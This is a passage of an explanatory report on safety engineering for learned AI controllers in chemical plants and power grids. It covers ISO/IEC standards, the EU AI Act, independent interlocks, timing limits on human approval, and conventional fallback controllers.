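ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers three arrangements, according to its summary: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Yokkaichi is an example of the second, since an agent moves the valves there while conventional interlocks stay active. In this arrangement the engineer mainly has to show that the interlocks are good enough, and the controller can remain a black box. Putting an agent inside the interlock itself would require far stronger evidence.

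The technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, contains a note on explainable AI and a section on supervision functions, which keep a system within safe limits much like a shield. Nemko Digital, a certification company, points out in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the report is informative and sets no requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain requirements. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the second part as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples and was still a committee draft in April 2026.

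None of these texts makes interpretability or formal proof a general condition for using a learned controller. The AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability, but only for high-risk systems and only as far as users need to interpret the output, and IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring proof, but only for safety functions.

### Is existing safety engineering enough?

Some operators think their current safeguards are sufficient. A member of the Yokkaichi staff said they can simply stop the agent and go back to normal operation. The European Commission reasons similarly about an AI tool that plans gas-pipeline maintenance. It excludes the tool from the high-risk class partly because the existing safety systems still work independently.

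Process engineers have always expected PID loops to fail and people to make mistakes, and they design interlocks to handle both. If the interlocks are independent and cover every serious hazard, it matters much less whether anyone can explain the controller.

But the controller's failure rate still matters, as the Yokkaichi calculation showed. If the interlock has to act once a year with a learned controller and had to act once in ten years with the old one, accidents become about ten times as frequent, even though the interlock is unchanged. Operators can watch for this by comparing how often interlocks and fixed limits act before and after they install the learned controller.

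Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene. That would weaken the Yokkaichi argument, because a plant can return to manual operation only while it has people who know how to run it manually.

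Their other concern is that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps run the grid, but it also needs electricity and communications. If a grid controller runs in a distant data centre, a large power cut could disable it just when the grid needs it most. The fallback therefore has to work locally, without the network.

Pendleton and colleagues' general claim about adoption is more plausible for AI as a whole than for controllers trained by RL, which still have few documented uses in heavy industry. But the timing of one product release supports the claim. Yokogawa began selling a control system with built-in AI functions in November 2026, more than a year before the EU's duties start and while the new safety standard was apparently unfinished. Most chemical plants that buy the system will probably be outside the EU's list anyway.

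### When nobody has time to approve an action

The advice to keep a human in the loop is hardest to follow when equipment reacts quickly. A power grid's frequency starts to fall as soon as a large generator fails. Before other equipment responds, it falls at a rate of roughly

f₀ · p / (2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, p is the missing share of the power, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the whole grid. If f₀ is 50 hertz, p is 10% and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second. If the grid starts to cut off customers at 49 hertz, a controller has 1.6 seconds to prevent it. Nobody can read an explanation in that time, let alone judge it.

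For frequency control, a rule that a person must approve every action therefore bans AI. It would exclude the neural controllers of Cui and colleagues, which have been proven stable, at least for a simplified grid. It would still allow a slower controller with no proof of stability, as long as a person approved each action.

The agencies' advice can more sensibly be read as calling for human review of only some decisions. In its summary, the NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency and one of the nine authors, asks for a human in the loop only for critical decisions. The full guidance suggests safety thresholds and independent sensors as points where a person can step in. If such thresholds stopped one in a thousand of the compressed-air agent's 17,280 daily decisions, an engineer would have about 17 cases a day to review, which is manageable.

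An automatic fallback must act first to keep the plant safe while the engineer decides what to do. The same applies to the AI Act's requirement that people be able to bring a system to a halt in a safe state. If an operator switches off a frequency controller and nothing replaces it, the grid is less safe than before, so the stop button should hand control to a conventional controller that is already running.

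People who review only the exceptions could also get out of practice. They could become less aware of the plant's state too, like the volunteers at the simulated formaldehyde plant. The agencies recommend training to preserve manual skills but don't suggest how often staff should practise.

Operators can prepare by working out, for each hazard, the Last Time To Decide, a measure grid operators use. A person can be the safeguard only if they can notice and understand the problem comfortably before that time. Otherwise an automatic device has to provide the protection. People should set the device's limits beforehand and decide, after it has acted, whether the learned controller may take over again.
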